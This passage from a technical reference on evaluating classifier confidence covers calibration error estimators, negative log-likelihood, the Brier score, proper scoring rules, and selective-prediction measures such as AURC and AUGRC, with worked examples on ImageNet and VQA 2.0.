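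For a bin of n answers that are each right with probability p, chance alone produces an average gap of about 0.8 · √(p(1 − p)/n). A perfectly calibrated model that gave 25,000 answers with confidence near 0.8 would therefore have an ECE of about 0.008 with 15 equal-sized bins and about 0.020 with 100. The noise also varies with a model's accuracy, and is largest when answers are right about half the time.

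Kumar and colleagues found that VGG16's estimated calibration error rose with finer bins, and that the rise was statistically significant, using confidence intervals from repeated resampling of the test images. But resampling measures how much an estimate varies and does not by itself remove an upward bias, so some of the rise could come from noise if the estimate was not corrected for that bias.

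A larger test set reduces the noise and allows finer bins, but no method works for every possible model. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, state that if a model's outputs cover an interval around some value c, any estimator of the mean squared gap is wrong on average by at least c(1 − c)/2 for some distribution of the data, however large the sample. At c = 0.5, this lower bound is 0.125.

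Each exact confidence value usually occurs only once, so a sample cannot show the accuracy at each value. Suppose that about 80% of the answers with confidence near 0.8 are right. Each may have had an 80% chance of being right, or answers at 0.8001 may always be right and answers at 0.8002 always wrong, in some irregular pattern. All practical estimators therefore assume that accuracy changes fairly smoothly with confidence, which is probably true of most trained networks.

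### Better bins and corrections for noise

Many ImageNet answers have confidence close to 1, so with equal-width bins the top bin is crowded while others may hold few answers. Equal-mass bins each hold the same number of answers, which avoids nearly empty bins and divides the crowded range more finely. However, a bin at the low end may span a wide range of confidence because few answers fall there. Equal-mass binning also still requires choosing the number of bins, and it did not prevent the problem in the VGG16 experiment. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* reports similar values from equal-width and equal-mass bins.

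Thresholded adaptive calibration error (TACE) discards predicted probabilities below a threshold, such as 0.01, groups the rest into equal-mass bins separately for each class, and averages the gaps over the bins. It therefore covers more than the top answer while keeping hundreds of near-zero probabilities from dominating the average. But the threshold determines which probabilities are included. If a model gives its top answer 0.90 and spreads the remaining 0.10 over 20 classes at 0.005 each, a threshold of 0.01 removes all 20, while a threshold of 0.001 keeps them.

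Ashukha and colleagues found that the ranking of ensembling methods by TACE changed with the threshold and the number of bins. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of nearly 2,000 recalibration experiments, cites work by Nixon and colleagues in which the choice of calibration measure changed the conclusions about which recalibration methods work. It also says that binned ECE favours recalibration methods that use bins, and that no estimator is widely accepted as satisfactory.

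Debiased estimators subtract the noise that one should expect. Kumar and colleagues took theirs from meteorology. For each bin, it computes

(acc(b) − conf(b))² − acc(b)(1 − acc(b)) / (n_b − 1)

and averages the results over the bins, weighted by their share of answers. Suppose a bin holds 100 answers with average confidence 0.80, of which 75 are right. The squared gap is 0.0025, but the correction for noise is 0.0019, which leaves only 0.0006. The root-mean-square gap falls from 0.05 to about 0.025.

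Kumar and colleagues proved that the number of answers the corrected estimator needs grows with the square root of the number of bins, while the number the uncorrected one needs grows in proportion to the number of bins. Researchers can therefore use finer bins with the same number of answers. The correction applies to squared gaps, not the absolute gaps in the ECE, and it cannot detect errors that cancel inside a bin.

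### Estimators without bins

A bin boundary at 0.80 separates answers with confidence 0.799 and 0.801, although these values are nearly equal. Kernel estimators avoid this by estimating the accuracy at each confidence level from all the other answers, giving more weight to those with closer confidence. The bandwidth sets how fast the weight falls with distance. If it is too wide, opposite errors cancel, as they do in wide bins. If it is too narrow, each estimate depends on only a few answers and is noisy.

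According to *Bandwidth Selection in Kernel Density Estimation for Model Calibration* (2026), kernel density estimators of calibration error are highly sensitive to the bandwidth, which researchers usually choose by maximum likelihood or by eye. Smooth ECE, a related method, removes this choice. It smooths the differences between outcomes and confidence, using the bandwidth that equals the calibration error computed with it.

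Chatterjee and Barber propose rankECE, which has neither bins nor a bandwidth:

1. Sort the answers by confidence.
2. For each answer, subtract its confidence from 1 if it was right and from 0 if it was wrong.
3. Multiply each difference by that of the next answer in the list.
4. Add up the products and divide by the number of answers.

Suppose two neighbouring answers have confidence 0.90 and 0.91, but each is right only 70% of the time. Correctness minus confidence averages −0.20 for the first and −0.21 for the second, so the product averages 0.042, close to the squared gap. For a calibrated model, both differences average zero and so does the product. The expected value of rankECE is never above the true mean squared gap and approaches it as the sample grows. It can still miss errors that change direction from one answer to the next, as the impossibility result implies. Chatterjee and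 Barber tested rankECE on simulated data and on the sentiment of Amazon and Yelp reviews, not on images.

Using separate answers to find the gap and to measure it also keeps noise from counting as error. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) fits a correction to four fifths of the answers and applies it to the rest. If the correction raises an answer's confidence, the method records the outcome (1 or 0) minus the original confidence. If the correction lowers it, the method records the original confidence minus the outcome. The average of these numbers equals the true gap if the correction always moves confidence in the right direction, even if it overshoots. Moves in the wrong direction reduce the average, so the method gives a lower bound in expectation.

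To compare estimators, Berta, Braun and colleagues needed models with a known error. They took the predictions of 176 real two-class models for tabular data, fitted a curve relating each model's predictions to the true frequencies, and drew new labels at random from that curve. Several common estimates were usually too high:

| Estimator of the average absolute gap | Share of trials with an estimate above the truth | Median ratio of estimate to truth |
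|---|---|---|
| ECE, 15 equal-width bins | 88% | 1.33 |
| ECE, 15 equal-mass bins | 75% | 1.21 |
| Smooth ECE | 87% | 1.43 |
| Kernel estimator | 97% | 2.20 |
| V-ECE | 27% | 0.84 |

The debiased estimator, which measures the squared gap, had a median ratio of 0.97. These models were mostly well calibrated, with a median true gap of 0.012, and the test sets had about 900 to 10,000 examples. The inflation should matter less on ImageNet, where test sets are larger and some errors are near or above 0.1. It could matter a great deal after recalibration, when papers report an ECE of 0.005.

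An estimator that inaccurately estimates the size of the error may still rank models well. In the same experiments, smooth ECE was better than V-ECE at ranking the two-class models by their absolute gap, because an overestimate common to all models does not change their order.

### Testing whether a gap is more than noise

A simple test simulates a perfectly calibrated model. It keeps the original confidence scores, randomly marks each answer right or wrong using its score as the probability of being right, and computes the ECE. Repeating this many times shows how large the ECE gets by chance. For the ten answers above, the simulated ECE is 0.20 or more about 30% of the time, so the measured 0.20 is no evidence of miscalibration.

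As Lane notes, the test will always reject perfect calibration if the sample is large enough, because no real model is perfectly calibrated. On 25,000 images, a calibration error too small to affect any decision can be statistically significant. Significant results for two models also do not show which is better calibrated. To compare them, one can resample the test images many times, compute both models' errors on each sample, and measure how much the difference varies. This shows the uncertainty in the comparison but does not remove any bias in the estimator.

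In *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So*, Moskvichev and Sejdinovic (2025) argue that because all models are miscalibrated, ranking them by calibration is more useful than testing whether each is perfectly calibrated. They also point out that ECE depends on how often a model gives each confidence score. Suppose two models are both right 80% of the time at confidence 0.9 and 60% of the time at confidence 0.6. If one gives 0.9 to 90% of its answers and the other to 10%, and both give 0.6 to the rest, their ECEs are 0.09 and 0.01, although a score of 0.9 overstates accuracy by the same amount in both.

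Whether this is a flaw depends on the purpose. A user of the first model does see more misleading scores. To compare what the scores mean, Moskvichev and Sejdinovic propose a kernel measure of full calibration that depends less on how often each prediction occurs. Calibration alone does not show whether a model is useful, since a model that always reports its overall accuracy as its confidence gets an almost perfect ECE.

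### How well current ImageNet models are calibrated

Several recent ImageNet models are underconfident, although overconfidence has been the standard finding about neural networks since Guo and colleagues' 2017 paper. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) measured the calibration of six networks on 90% of the validation images, using 15 equal-mass bins, and kept the other 10% for recalibration. The three newer networks, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, were all underconfident. The researchers had downloaded these models already pretrained on the larger ImageNet-22k collection and fine-tuned on the usual 1,000 classes.

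ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094. If it was underconfident at nearly every confidence level, its average confidence was about 77%. An older vision transformer (ViT) was less accurate, at 81.8%, but had an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling, which adjusts a single number, reduced ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016 and the ViT's to 0.021, so it corrected most of ConvNeXt's larger initial error.

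*Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* covers more models and also finds most of them underconfident. It gives the average ECE for each model family before and after recalibration. The last column uses the version of histogram binning that corrects only the top answer's confidence.

| Family | Original ECE | After temperature scaling | After histogram binning |
|---|---|---|---|
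| ResNet | 0.153 | 0.027 | 0.006 |
| EfficientNet | 0.157 | 0.035 | 0.004 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.165 | 0.037 | 0.005 |
| ViT | 0.044 | 0.041 | 0.005 |
| Swin | 0.059 | 0.036 | 0.005 |
| CLIP | 0.020 | 0.019 | 0.008 |

CLIP, which classifies an image by matching it to text descriptions, had the lowest ECE before recalibration and the highest after histogram binning. Temperature scaling hardly lowered the ECE for the ViT family. In the two networks whose reliability diagrams the paper shows, a ResNet-50 and a ViT, temperature scaling turned underconfidence into slight overconfidence. The ECE can therefore stay nearly the same while the direction of the error reverses. The very low values in the last column probably understate the error, since both the correction and the ECE use bins. They are also small enough that sampling noise could make up much of them.

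The results for ResNet-50 suggest that architecture alone does not determine whether a network is overconfident or underconfident. Hekler and colleagues class it with the older models, which they associate with overconfidence, yet the ResNet-50 in the other study was strongly underconfident. The two teams probably used versions trained in different ways. Some recent training methods discourage extreme confidence, such as label smoothing, which trains a network to give the labelled class a probability slightly below 1. Hekler and colleagues list training methods, pretraining data and architecture as possible causes of the underconfidence, but they did not train models to separate the effects of each. Pretraining on a larger collection cannot be the whole explanation, because their better calibrated ViT was also pretrained that way.

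Newly trained networks can still be overconfident. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) found that several models were best calibrated early in training and then became overconfident, while their accuracy rose only slightly. A ResNet-50 with ordinary training ended with an ECE of 0.055 on Tiny-ImageNet, a 200-class small version of ImageNet, and 0.092 on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. Label smoothing lowered these figures to 0.038 and 0.040. The results fit the idea that calibration depends heavily on the training method. They don't contradict the reports of underconfidence on ImageNet, because none of the experiments used the full benchmark.

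ImageNet's wrong labels probably make the underconfidence look smaller than it is, because they lower a model's measured accuracy and leave its confidence unchanged.

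## Negative log-likelihood and the Brier score

Papers often report the negative log-likelihood (NLL) and the Brier score alongside ECE, because a low ECE does not guarantee useful confidence scores. Both measures compare the predicted probabilities with each image's true label, so they need no bins.

### How the two scores work

The NLL uses only p_i, the probability that the model gave to the true label of image i:

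NLL = −(1/N) · [log p_1 + … + log p_N]

The logarithm is the natural one. The Brier score also uses the other classes. With p_ik for the probability of class k on image i, and y_ik equal to 1 for the true label and 0 for every other class, it is

Brier = (1/N) · Σ_i Σ_k (p_ik − y_ik)²

Lower is better for both, and 0 is perfect. With two classes, a single image costs:

| Probability of the true label | NLL | Brier score |
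|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 1.96 |
| 0.0001 | 9.21 | 2.00 |

Both scores penalize confident errors heavily, but the Brier score never exceeds 2, while the NLL has no upper limit. If a model gives a true label a probability of exactly 0, the NLL of the whole test set is infinite. Some programs avoid this by replacing zeros with a tiny number, and the result then depends on which number. The NLL for such an image is 13.8 with a floor of one in a million and 27.6 with a floor of one in a trillion. *RCProb* (2026), a paper on extracting rules from decision trees, reports the Brier score beside the NLL because the Brier score does not depend on this choice.

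The difference matters on ImageNet because some of its labels are wrong. Suppose a classifier assigns a probability of 0.999 to the class the photograph shows and spreads the rest evenly over the other 999 classes, so each gets about one in a million. If the label is wrong, the image's NLL is 13.8. If this happens on 1% of the images, it adds 0.14 to the average NLL but only 0.02 to the Brier score.

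Unlike the ECE, both scores distinguish the two classifiers that label a sidewinder "horned viper" with confidence 0.6. The one that gives "sidewinder" a probability of 0.39 has an NLL of 0.94 on this image, and the one that gives it 0.001 has an NLL of 6.91. Their Brier scores are about 0.73 and 1.36, if the second classifier spreads the rest of its probability thinly over the other classes.

Papers define the Brier score in different ways. Ashukha and colleagues also divide by the number of classes, which makes their values on ImageNet 1,000 times smaller than those from the formula above. In two-class problems, some authors count only one of the classes, which halves the score.

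### Why honest probabilities score best

Suppose a photograph has a 70% chance of showing a sidewinder and a 30% chance of showing a horned viper. A forecaster who knows this can still report any probability. The table gives the average penalty for four different reports. Its last column uses a simpler score, the absolute difference between the reported probability of a sidewinder and the outcome (1 for a sidewinder, 0 for a horned viper).

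| Reported probability of "sidewinder" | NLL | Brier score | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | infinite | 0.60 | 0.30 |

The forecaster does best by reporting 0.7 under the NLL and the Brier score, but by exaggerating to 1.0 under the absolute difference.

For any true probability q, the expected NLL and the expected Brier score are both lowest when the reported probability p equals q. The expected NLL is −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p), and its slope, −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), is zero only at p = q. The expected Brier score is 2(p − q)² + 2q(1 − q), and only its first term depends on p.

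Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the distribution from which the outcome is drawn. The rule is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. The NLL and the Brier score are strictly proper. The error rate is proper but not strictly so, because any report that gives the same class a probability above 0.5 leads to the same answer. Brier published his score in 1950 to check weather forecasts. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), McCarthy gave the first general description of proper rules in 1956, and they came into use in meteorology, economics and psychology in the 1970s.

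The ECE is not strictly proper, because a constant confidence equal to the model's accuracy also brings it to zero.

### Splitting a score into calibration and refinement

Take all the answers to which a model gives confidence p, and let c be the share of them that are right. For simplicity, score only the confidence in the answer, against 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. The average squared difference in this group is

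c(1 − p)² + (1 − c)p² = (p − c)² + c(1 − c)

and the average NLL is

−c log p − (1 − c) log(1 − p) = KL(c ‖ p) + H(c)

Here KL(c ‖ p) = c log(c/p) + (1 − c) log((1 − c)/(1 − p)) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and H(c) = −c log c − (1 − c) log(1 − c) is the entropy. In both lines, the term that contains p is the calibration part, which is zero only if confidence equals accuracy. The other term, called refinement, does not depend on p. It is small if c is near 0 or 1, so it measures how well the model's scores separate right answers from wrong ones. Averaging over all the groups gives the split for the whole test set.

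The same split applies to the full list of probabilities, with c as the list of true class frequencies among images that receive the same prediction. In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) trace the split to Sanders, who found it for the Brier score in 1963, and to Bröcker, who extended it to all proper scores in 2009.

The two calibrated models with 70% accuracy from the beginning of this reference show what the parts measure. The last row shows the second model with its scores halved.

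| Confidence | Squared difference: calibration + refinement | NLL: calibration + refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.70 | 0 + 0.210 = 0.210 | 0 + 0.611 = 0.611 |
| 0.96 or 0.44 | 0 + 0.142 = 0.142 | 0 + 0.427 = 0.427 |
| 0.48 or 0.22 | 0.139 + 0.142 = 0.282 | 0.341 + 0.427 = 0.768 |

The first two models both have an ECE of zero, but the one whose confidence separates correct from incorrect answers has better proper scores. Halving that model's confidence scores does not change its refinement, but adds so much calibration error that its total is worse than the constant model's. A poor total therefore does not show whether a model is bad at separating correct from incorrect answers or only has its confidence on the wrong scale, which is much easier to fix.

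Berta and colleagues prove that refinement is the lowest loss achievable by relabelling the model's outputs, which means replacing each predicted list of probabilities with another one. The calibration error is the amount by which the best relabelling would reduce the loss. A finite test set is not enough to search all possible relabellings, so they propose using temperature scaling instead. The loss after temperature scaling estimates refinement, and the drop in loss estimates the calibration error. Temperature scaling cannot change refinement, because it never merges two different predictions into one. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) concludes from this that, for two-class problems with unlimited data, any improvement in NLL from temperature scaling must come from better calibration.

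The estimate has a known bias because a single temperature usually leaves some miscalibration, which the method counts as refinement. Berta and colleagues show that no miscalibration remains for a linear two-class model on data from two balanced Gaussian clusters, but this case is much simpler than ImageNet.

*Proper Calibeating* (2026) points out that two proper scores can also disagree about refinement. Suppose a third model with 70% accuracy gives 400 of its 1,000 answers a confidence of 1, and all 400 are right. It gives the other 600 a confidence of 0.5, and half of them are right. Its NLL is 0.416, better than the 0.427 of the model with scores of 0.96 and 0.44, but its squared difference is 0.150, worse than that model's 0.142. The NLL rewards complete certainty more when it is justified. In practice, such reversals seem uncommon among similar models. Ashukha and colleagues found a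 strong linear correlation between the two scores across many ensembles on ImageNet and two smaller datasets.

The split also helps explain why classifiers need recalibration even though most learn by minimising the NLL, a strictly proper score, on their training images. Mattei and Loureiro call this an apparent paradox. Berta and colleagues describe a common pattern in which a network separates its training images almost perfectly and can then lower the training loss further by raising its confidence. It still makes mistakes on new images, so the same confidence is too high there, even though its ability to tell classes apart may still be improving. In their experiments with small images, the calibration and refinement parts of the loss reached their lowest points at different stages of training. Stopping where the validation loss after temperature scaling was lowest, and then applying the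 temperature, generally gave a lower test loss than stopping where the raw validation loss was lowest.

### A constant confidence that beats every recalibration method on ECE

Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, tried the constant-confidence model on ImageNet. They set aside 10,000 of the 50,000 validation images for recalibration and measured the accuracy of a popular pretrained vision transformer on them. They then kept the model's answers on the other 40,000 images but assigned that accuracy as the confidence of every answer. They divided the remaining probability equally among the other 999 classes, because computing the NLL and the Brier score requires probabilities for those classes too.

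They compared this trick with three standard methods, using the versions of histogram binning and isotonic regression that correct each class separately:

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | NLL | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.14% | 9.42% | 0.65 | 0.227 |
| Temperature scaling | 85.14% | 2.59% | 0.57 | 0.220 |
| Histogram binning | 82.03% | 5.06% | infinite | 0.272 |
| Isotonic regression | 83.82% | 4.53% | infinite | 0.241 |
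| Constant confidence | 85.14% | 0.18% | 1.45 | 0.275 |

The constant is the best method in the table by accuracy and ECE, but it more than doubled the NLL. Better estimators of calibration error do not reveal this weakness either. Equal-mass bins and smooth ECE also gave 0.18%, which is the difference between the model's accuracy on the two sets of images.

The value of 1.45 follows from the accuracy. On the 85.14% of images that the model gets right, the true label has a probability of about 0.8514, which costs 0.161. On the other 14.86%, the true label is one of the 999 remaining classes. Each of these has a probability of 0.1486/999, or about 0.00015, which costs 8.81. The average is

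0.8514 × 0.161 + 0.1486 × 8.81 = 0.137 + 1.309 = 1.45

About 0.42 of this comes from uncertainty about whether the answer is right. The other 1.03, which equals 0.1486 × log 999, comes from treating all the remaining classes as equally likely. Fixing the top confidence at 0.85 but keeping the original proportions among the other classes would presumably add much less than 1.03, and the trick would then be harder to detect from the NLL. Chidambaram and Ge mention that cleverer versions are possible.

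The trick also works on other networks. For a ResNet-50 with 80.33% accuracy, the ECE fell from 8.68% to 0.28% while the NLL rose from 0.94 to 1.85.

Temperature scaling was the only one of the three standard methods that improved every measure. It reduced the NLL by 0.085 and leaves refinement unchanged, so at least about 13% of the original NLL was calibration error. Most of the remaining 0.57 is probably refinement, and reducing that would require a better network.

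Histogram binning and isotonic regression roughly halved the ECE, but both reduced accuracy and have worse Brier scores than the original model. With about ten recalibration images per class, many bins contain no image of the class in question, so the corrected probability is 0. A single test image of that class in such a bin makes the average NLL infinite, as happened with both methods. The NLL therefore cannot be used to rank them, but isotonic regression has the better Brier score. Histogram binning's Brier score is hardly better than the constant's.

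Histogram binning that corrects only the top answer's confidence assigns this constant confidence to every answer if it uses a single bin. With 15 bins, it keeps some of the differences in confidence between answers, but the ECE doesn't measure how many. The very low ECEs that this kind of binning reached in the previous section therefore don't prove that the corrected confidence is useful.

Chidambaram and Ge name several widely cited papers whose main results are accuracy and ECE, an evaluation that the trick would pass. They recommend always adding a proper score, computed over all the classes. Some studies apply the Brier score only to the confidence in the top answer. A model that always picks a wrong class out of 1,000, with confidence 0.002, would then score 0.000004, which is almost perfect, although its Brier score over all the classes is about 1.

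### The temperature objection and the calibrated log-likelihood

The main weakness of the raw NLL is that it depends on the temperature a network has after training. Suppose one two-class model is right 90% of the time and always has confidence 0.99, while another is right 85% of the time and always has confidence 0.85. Their NLLs are 0.47 and 0.42, so the less accurate model scores better. Dividing the first model's logits by 2.09 lowers its confidence to 0.90 and its NLL to 0.33. The second model is already at its best temperature, so the ranking reverses.

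Ashukha and colleagues argue that comparing methods at their original temperatures can produce any ranking. They propose the calibrated log-likelihood, which is the log-likelihood at the best temperature. Its negative is the calibrated NLL, where lower is better. This metric evaluates the model and its temperature correction together, so it leaves out any calibration error that adjusting the temperature can fix.

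Holding back training images to fit the temperature would put the model at a disadvantage against models that trained on everything. Setting aside part of the test set avoids this, but leaves fewer images for the measurement and makes the result noisier. Ashukha and colleagues use every test image for both purposes:

1. Divide the test set at random into two equal halves.
2. Fit the temperature on one half and compute the log-likelihood on the other.
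3. Swap the halves and do the same again.
4. Repeat the procedure with five random divisions and average the results.

No image affects the temperature at which it is itself scored.

Their clearest case for the measure comes from ImageNet. They trained 50 ResNet-50 networks and formed ensembles of different sizes. Normally, every network in an ensemble sees the same central part of the photograph. With test-time augmentation, each sees a different random crop, which may be flipped left to right, so the number of forward passes stays the same. Augmentation made the ensembles more accurate but worsened their raw log-likelihood, as if it had damaged their probabilities. After temperature scaling, the larger ensembles did better with augmentation than without it:

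| Networks | Error, central crop | Error, random crops | Calibrated NLL, central crop | Calibrated NLL, random crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.90% | 20.16% | 0.805 | 0.793 |
| 50 | 20.63% | 19.39% | 0.788 | 0.739 |

Ashukha and colleagues attribute the miscalibration to the severe crops usually used for ImageNet, and found that milder crops avoid it. A severe crop can remove most of the object, so the networks probably disagree more and their average becomes too cautious. A temperature below 1 would correct that. The benefit still depends on having enough crops. With five networks, augmentation worsened even the calibrated NLL, from 0.823 to 0.855. But with 50 random crops, a single network reached 0.805, the same as ten networks all given the central crop.

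The choice of measure also affects how much Bayesian methods seem to help. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, networks with dropout or variational inference had better raw log-likelihoods than ordinary single networks. For three of the four architectures, most of that advantage disappeared once every method used its best temperature. Much of the advantage there came from a better overall level of confidence, which temperature scaling provides with very little computation.

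The raw NLL is worth reporting as well, because someone who uses a model without recalibrating it gets the raw probabilities, with all their errors. The calibrated NLL also adds little information about confidence beyond what accuracy provides. Across the ensembles that Ashukha and colleagues tested, accuracy had a correlation above 0.86 with the raw log-likelihood and above 0.95 with the calibrated one. The split into calibration and refinement would suggest this result, since fitting the temperature removes much of the calibration error and leaves mostly refinement, which reflects how well the model tells the classes apart. A model that predicts the right class more often will usually do that better too. Ashukha and colleagues nevertheless base their main comparison on the calibrated log-likelihood, expressing each method's performance as the size of an equally good deep ensemble.

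### Cross-entropy on VQA 2.0

On VQA 2.0, several answers can earn credit for the same question, so there is no single true label whose probability could enter the NLL. Models with sigmoid outputs usually treat each of the 3,129 candidate answers as a separate yes-or-no question and add up the losses. With s_k for the output for answer k and t_k for the credit it earns, between 0 and 1, the summed binary cross-entropy for one question is

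BCE = −Σ_k [t_k log s_k + (1 − t_k) log(1 − s_k)]

The expected loss for each answer is lowest when s_k equals that answer's expected credit, by the same calculation as for the NLL. An ideal output of 0.6 for "tan" therefore means that "tan" earns an average credit of 0.6 on questions like this one.

Suppose the annotators' answers give "white" full credit and "tan" 0.6. A model outputs 0.9 for "white", 0.6 for "tan" and 0.0001 for each of the other 3,127 answers. "White" adds 0.105 to the loss, and "tan" adds 0.673 even though its output equals its credit. The other answers add 0.0001 each, or 0.313 together, so the total is 1.09.

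Wieczorek and colleagues report this measure and the ordinary NLL in similar columns. Their ResNet-50 has an NLL of 0.86 to 0.91 on ImageNet, depending on how they compute the predictions. On VQA 2.0, the base version of BEiT-3 has a cross-entropy of 2.70 to 2.74, and ViLT, a smaller and less accurate model, has 3.02 to 3.13. The two losses are calculated differently, so the roughly threefold gap doesn't measure how much worse the VQA models' probabilities are. The VQA figures are evidently sums over the candidate answers, since an average over 3,129 answers would be around 0.001. Partial credit also keeps the minimum loss above 0. In the example above, a model whose outputs matched every credit exactly would still have a loss of 0.673, while a perfect ImageNet classifier could reach 0. The cross-entropy also adds a separate penalty for probability on wrong answers. If a model gives the only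 right answer 0.9 and a single wrong one 0.1, the NLL is 0.105 and the cross-entropy is 0.21.

The cross-entropy can still rank models that share the same questions, candidate answers and credits, but fitting a temperature makes much less difference to this comparison than to one on ImageNet. In Wieczorek and colleagues' experiments, temperature scaling left the cross-entropy of both VQA models' mean networks unchanged to two decimal places. Their ECEs fell only slightly, from 3.83% to 3.74% for BEiT-3 and from 7.72% to 7.68% for ViLT, while the ECE of the ResNet-50 on ImageNet fell from 3.48% to 1.34%.

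The thousands of small outputs are a likely reason the fitted temperature stays near 1, even if confidence in the top answer is too high. A temperature above 1 also raises the sigmoid outputs that are correctly close to zero. In the example with "white" and "tan", a temperature of 1.1 raises each output of 0.0001 to 0.00023, and the combined loss from the 3,127 wrong answers rises from 0.31 to 0.72. This increase is larger than the reduction in loss that most questions could get from a better confidence in the top answer. A correction fitted only to the top answer and the credit it receives would not have this problem.

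## Selective prediction: risk, coverage and the ranking of answers

Selective prediction lets a model abstain when its confidence is too low. Its success depends less on the exact confidence values than on whether right answers score higher than wrong ones, so it has its own measures.

### The selector and the risk-coverage curve

In a selective model, one part produces an answer and another, the selector, scores it and accepts it if the score reaches a threshold. The score is usually the highest softmax or sigmoid output, but it can also come from a separate network trained to spot errors. It need not lie between 0 and 1.

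Two quantities describe the result at a given threshold:

coverage = accepted answers / all inputs

risk = total loss on the accepted answers / accepted answers

On ImageNet, a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a right answer 0, so risk is the error rate among accepted answers. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) recommends allowing other losses, for example when some classes are much rarer than others. On VQA 2.0, the loss is 1 minus the VQA accuracy, so an answer with an accuracy of 0.6 has a loss of 0.4.

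Suppose a model answers five questions. In order of falling confidence, its answers are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. Lowering the threshold admits them one at a time:

| Answers accepted | Latest answer | Coverage | Errors accepted | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 20% | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | right | 40% | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | wrong | 60% | 1 | 33% |
| 4 | right | 80% | 1 | 25% |
| 5 | wrong | 100% | 2 | 40% |

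Plotting the last column against the third gives the risk-coverage curve. Risk tends to rise with coverage, but it can fall, as it does here when the fourth answer is added.

Coverage at risk, or C@R, is the largest coverage at which the risk is no higher than R. In this example, C@25% is 80% and C@10% is 40%. Some papers state the limit as a required accuracy instead, so coverage at 99% accuracy is the same as C@1%.

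### One number for the whole curve

C@R suits a user who knows how much risk is tolerable. Researchers who want to compare methods without fixing a risk level often use the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which is the average risk over all levels of coverage. For the five answers it is

(0 + 0 + 0.333 + 0.25 + 0.4) / 5 = 0.197

If all three right answers came first, the AURC would be (0 + 0 + 0 + 0.25 + 0.4) / 5 = 0.13. No ordering can do better, because the model must accept both errors to reach full coverage. Excess AURC subtracts this minimum, which leaves 0.067. It is meant to isolate the quality of the ranking, but it still depends on accuracy.

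AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures ranking more directly. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The example has three right answers and two wrong ones, which make six pairs. Only the pair formed by the third and fourth answers is in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a model that assigns every answer the same confidence scores 0.5.

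AUROC does not measure how many answers are wrong. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, imagine a stock-market model that is right 40% of the time and always has confidence 0.6 when right and 0.4 when wrong. Its AUROC is 1. An investor who followed only the predictions with confidence 0.6 would never lose, but would have to skip the other 60% of predictions.

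### The flaw that AUGRC removes

AURC gives a great deal of weight to errors near the top of the list. An error in position r raises the risk at every coverage from that point on, and it raises it most where few answers have been accepted. In a list of N answers, it adds

(1/N) · [1/r + 1/(r + 1) + … + 1/N]

to the AURC. With five answers, an error in first place adds 0.457, one in third place 0.157 and one in last place 0.04.

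A model can have a better (lower) AURC than another despite being worse in both accuracy and ranking. For example, two models each answer ten questions, ranked from most to least confident. Model A makes its errors in positions 1, 9 and 10, and model B in positions 4, 5, 7 and 9, yet model B has the lower AURC.

| | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 0.67 | 0.324 | 0.115 |
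| Model B | 60% | 0.63 | 0.263 | 0.170 |

Lower is better in the last two columns. Model A is more accurate and ranks its answers better, but its AURC is worse because its top-ranked answer is wrong.

The last column is a measure that Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, designed to avoid this. They replace risk with generalised risk, which divides the accepted errors by the number of all inputs instead of the number of accepted answers. An early error then counts the same at every coverage. The area under the new curve is the AUGRC, and with a for accuracy it equals

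AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · a · (1 − a) + ½ (1 − a)²

For the list of five answers, the AUGRC is 0.167 × 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12. The second term, 0.08, is the AUGRC of a perfect ranking. The AUGRC equals half the probability that two randomly drawn answers are either both wrong, or one right and one wrong with the wrong one ranked higher. It improves if accuracy or AUROC improves and the other stays the same.

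Traub and colleagues found a real case on CIFAR-10 that resembles models A and B. One method was better than another in both accuracy and ranking but had a worse AURC. A handful of its 446 errors caused the reversal. The method made these errors with very high confidence, on images that were ambiguous or mislabeled. In a benchmark of 13 confidence scores on six datasets, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed which three scores ranked highest on five of the datasets.

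Whether the extra weight is a flaw depends on the use. Generalised risk falls whenever a model answers less often, even if its remaining answers are no more reliable. A model with a 20% error rate that accepts a random tenth of its answers has a generalised risk of 2%, but each accepted answer still has a 20% chance of being wrong. Traub and colleagues therefore keep ordinary risk for reporting performance at a chosen threshold and recommend AUGRC for comparing methods over all thresholds.

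### Why coverage at low risk is uncertain

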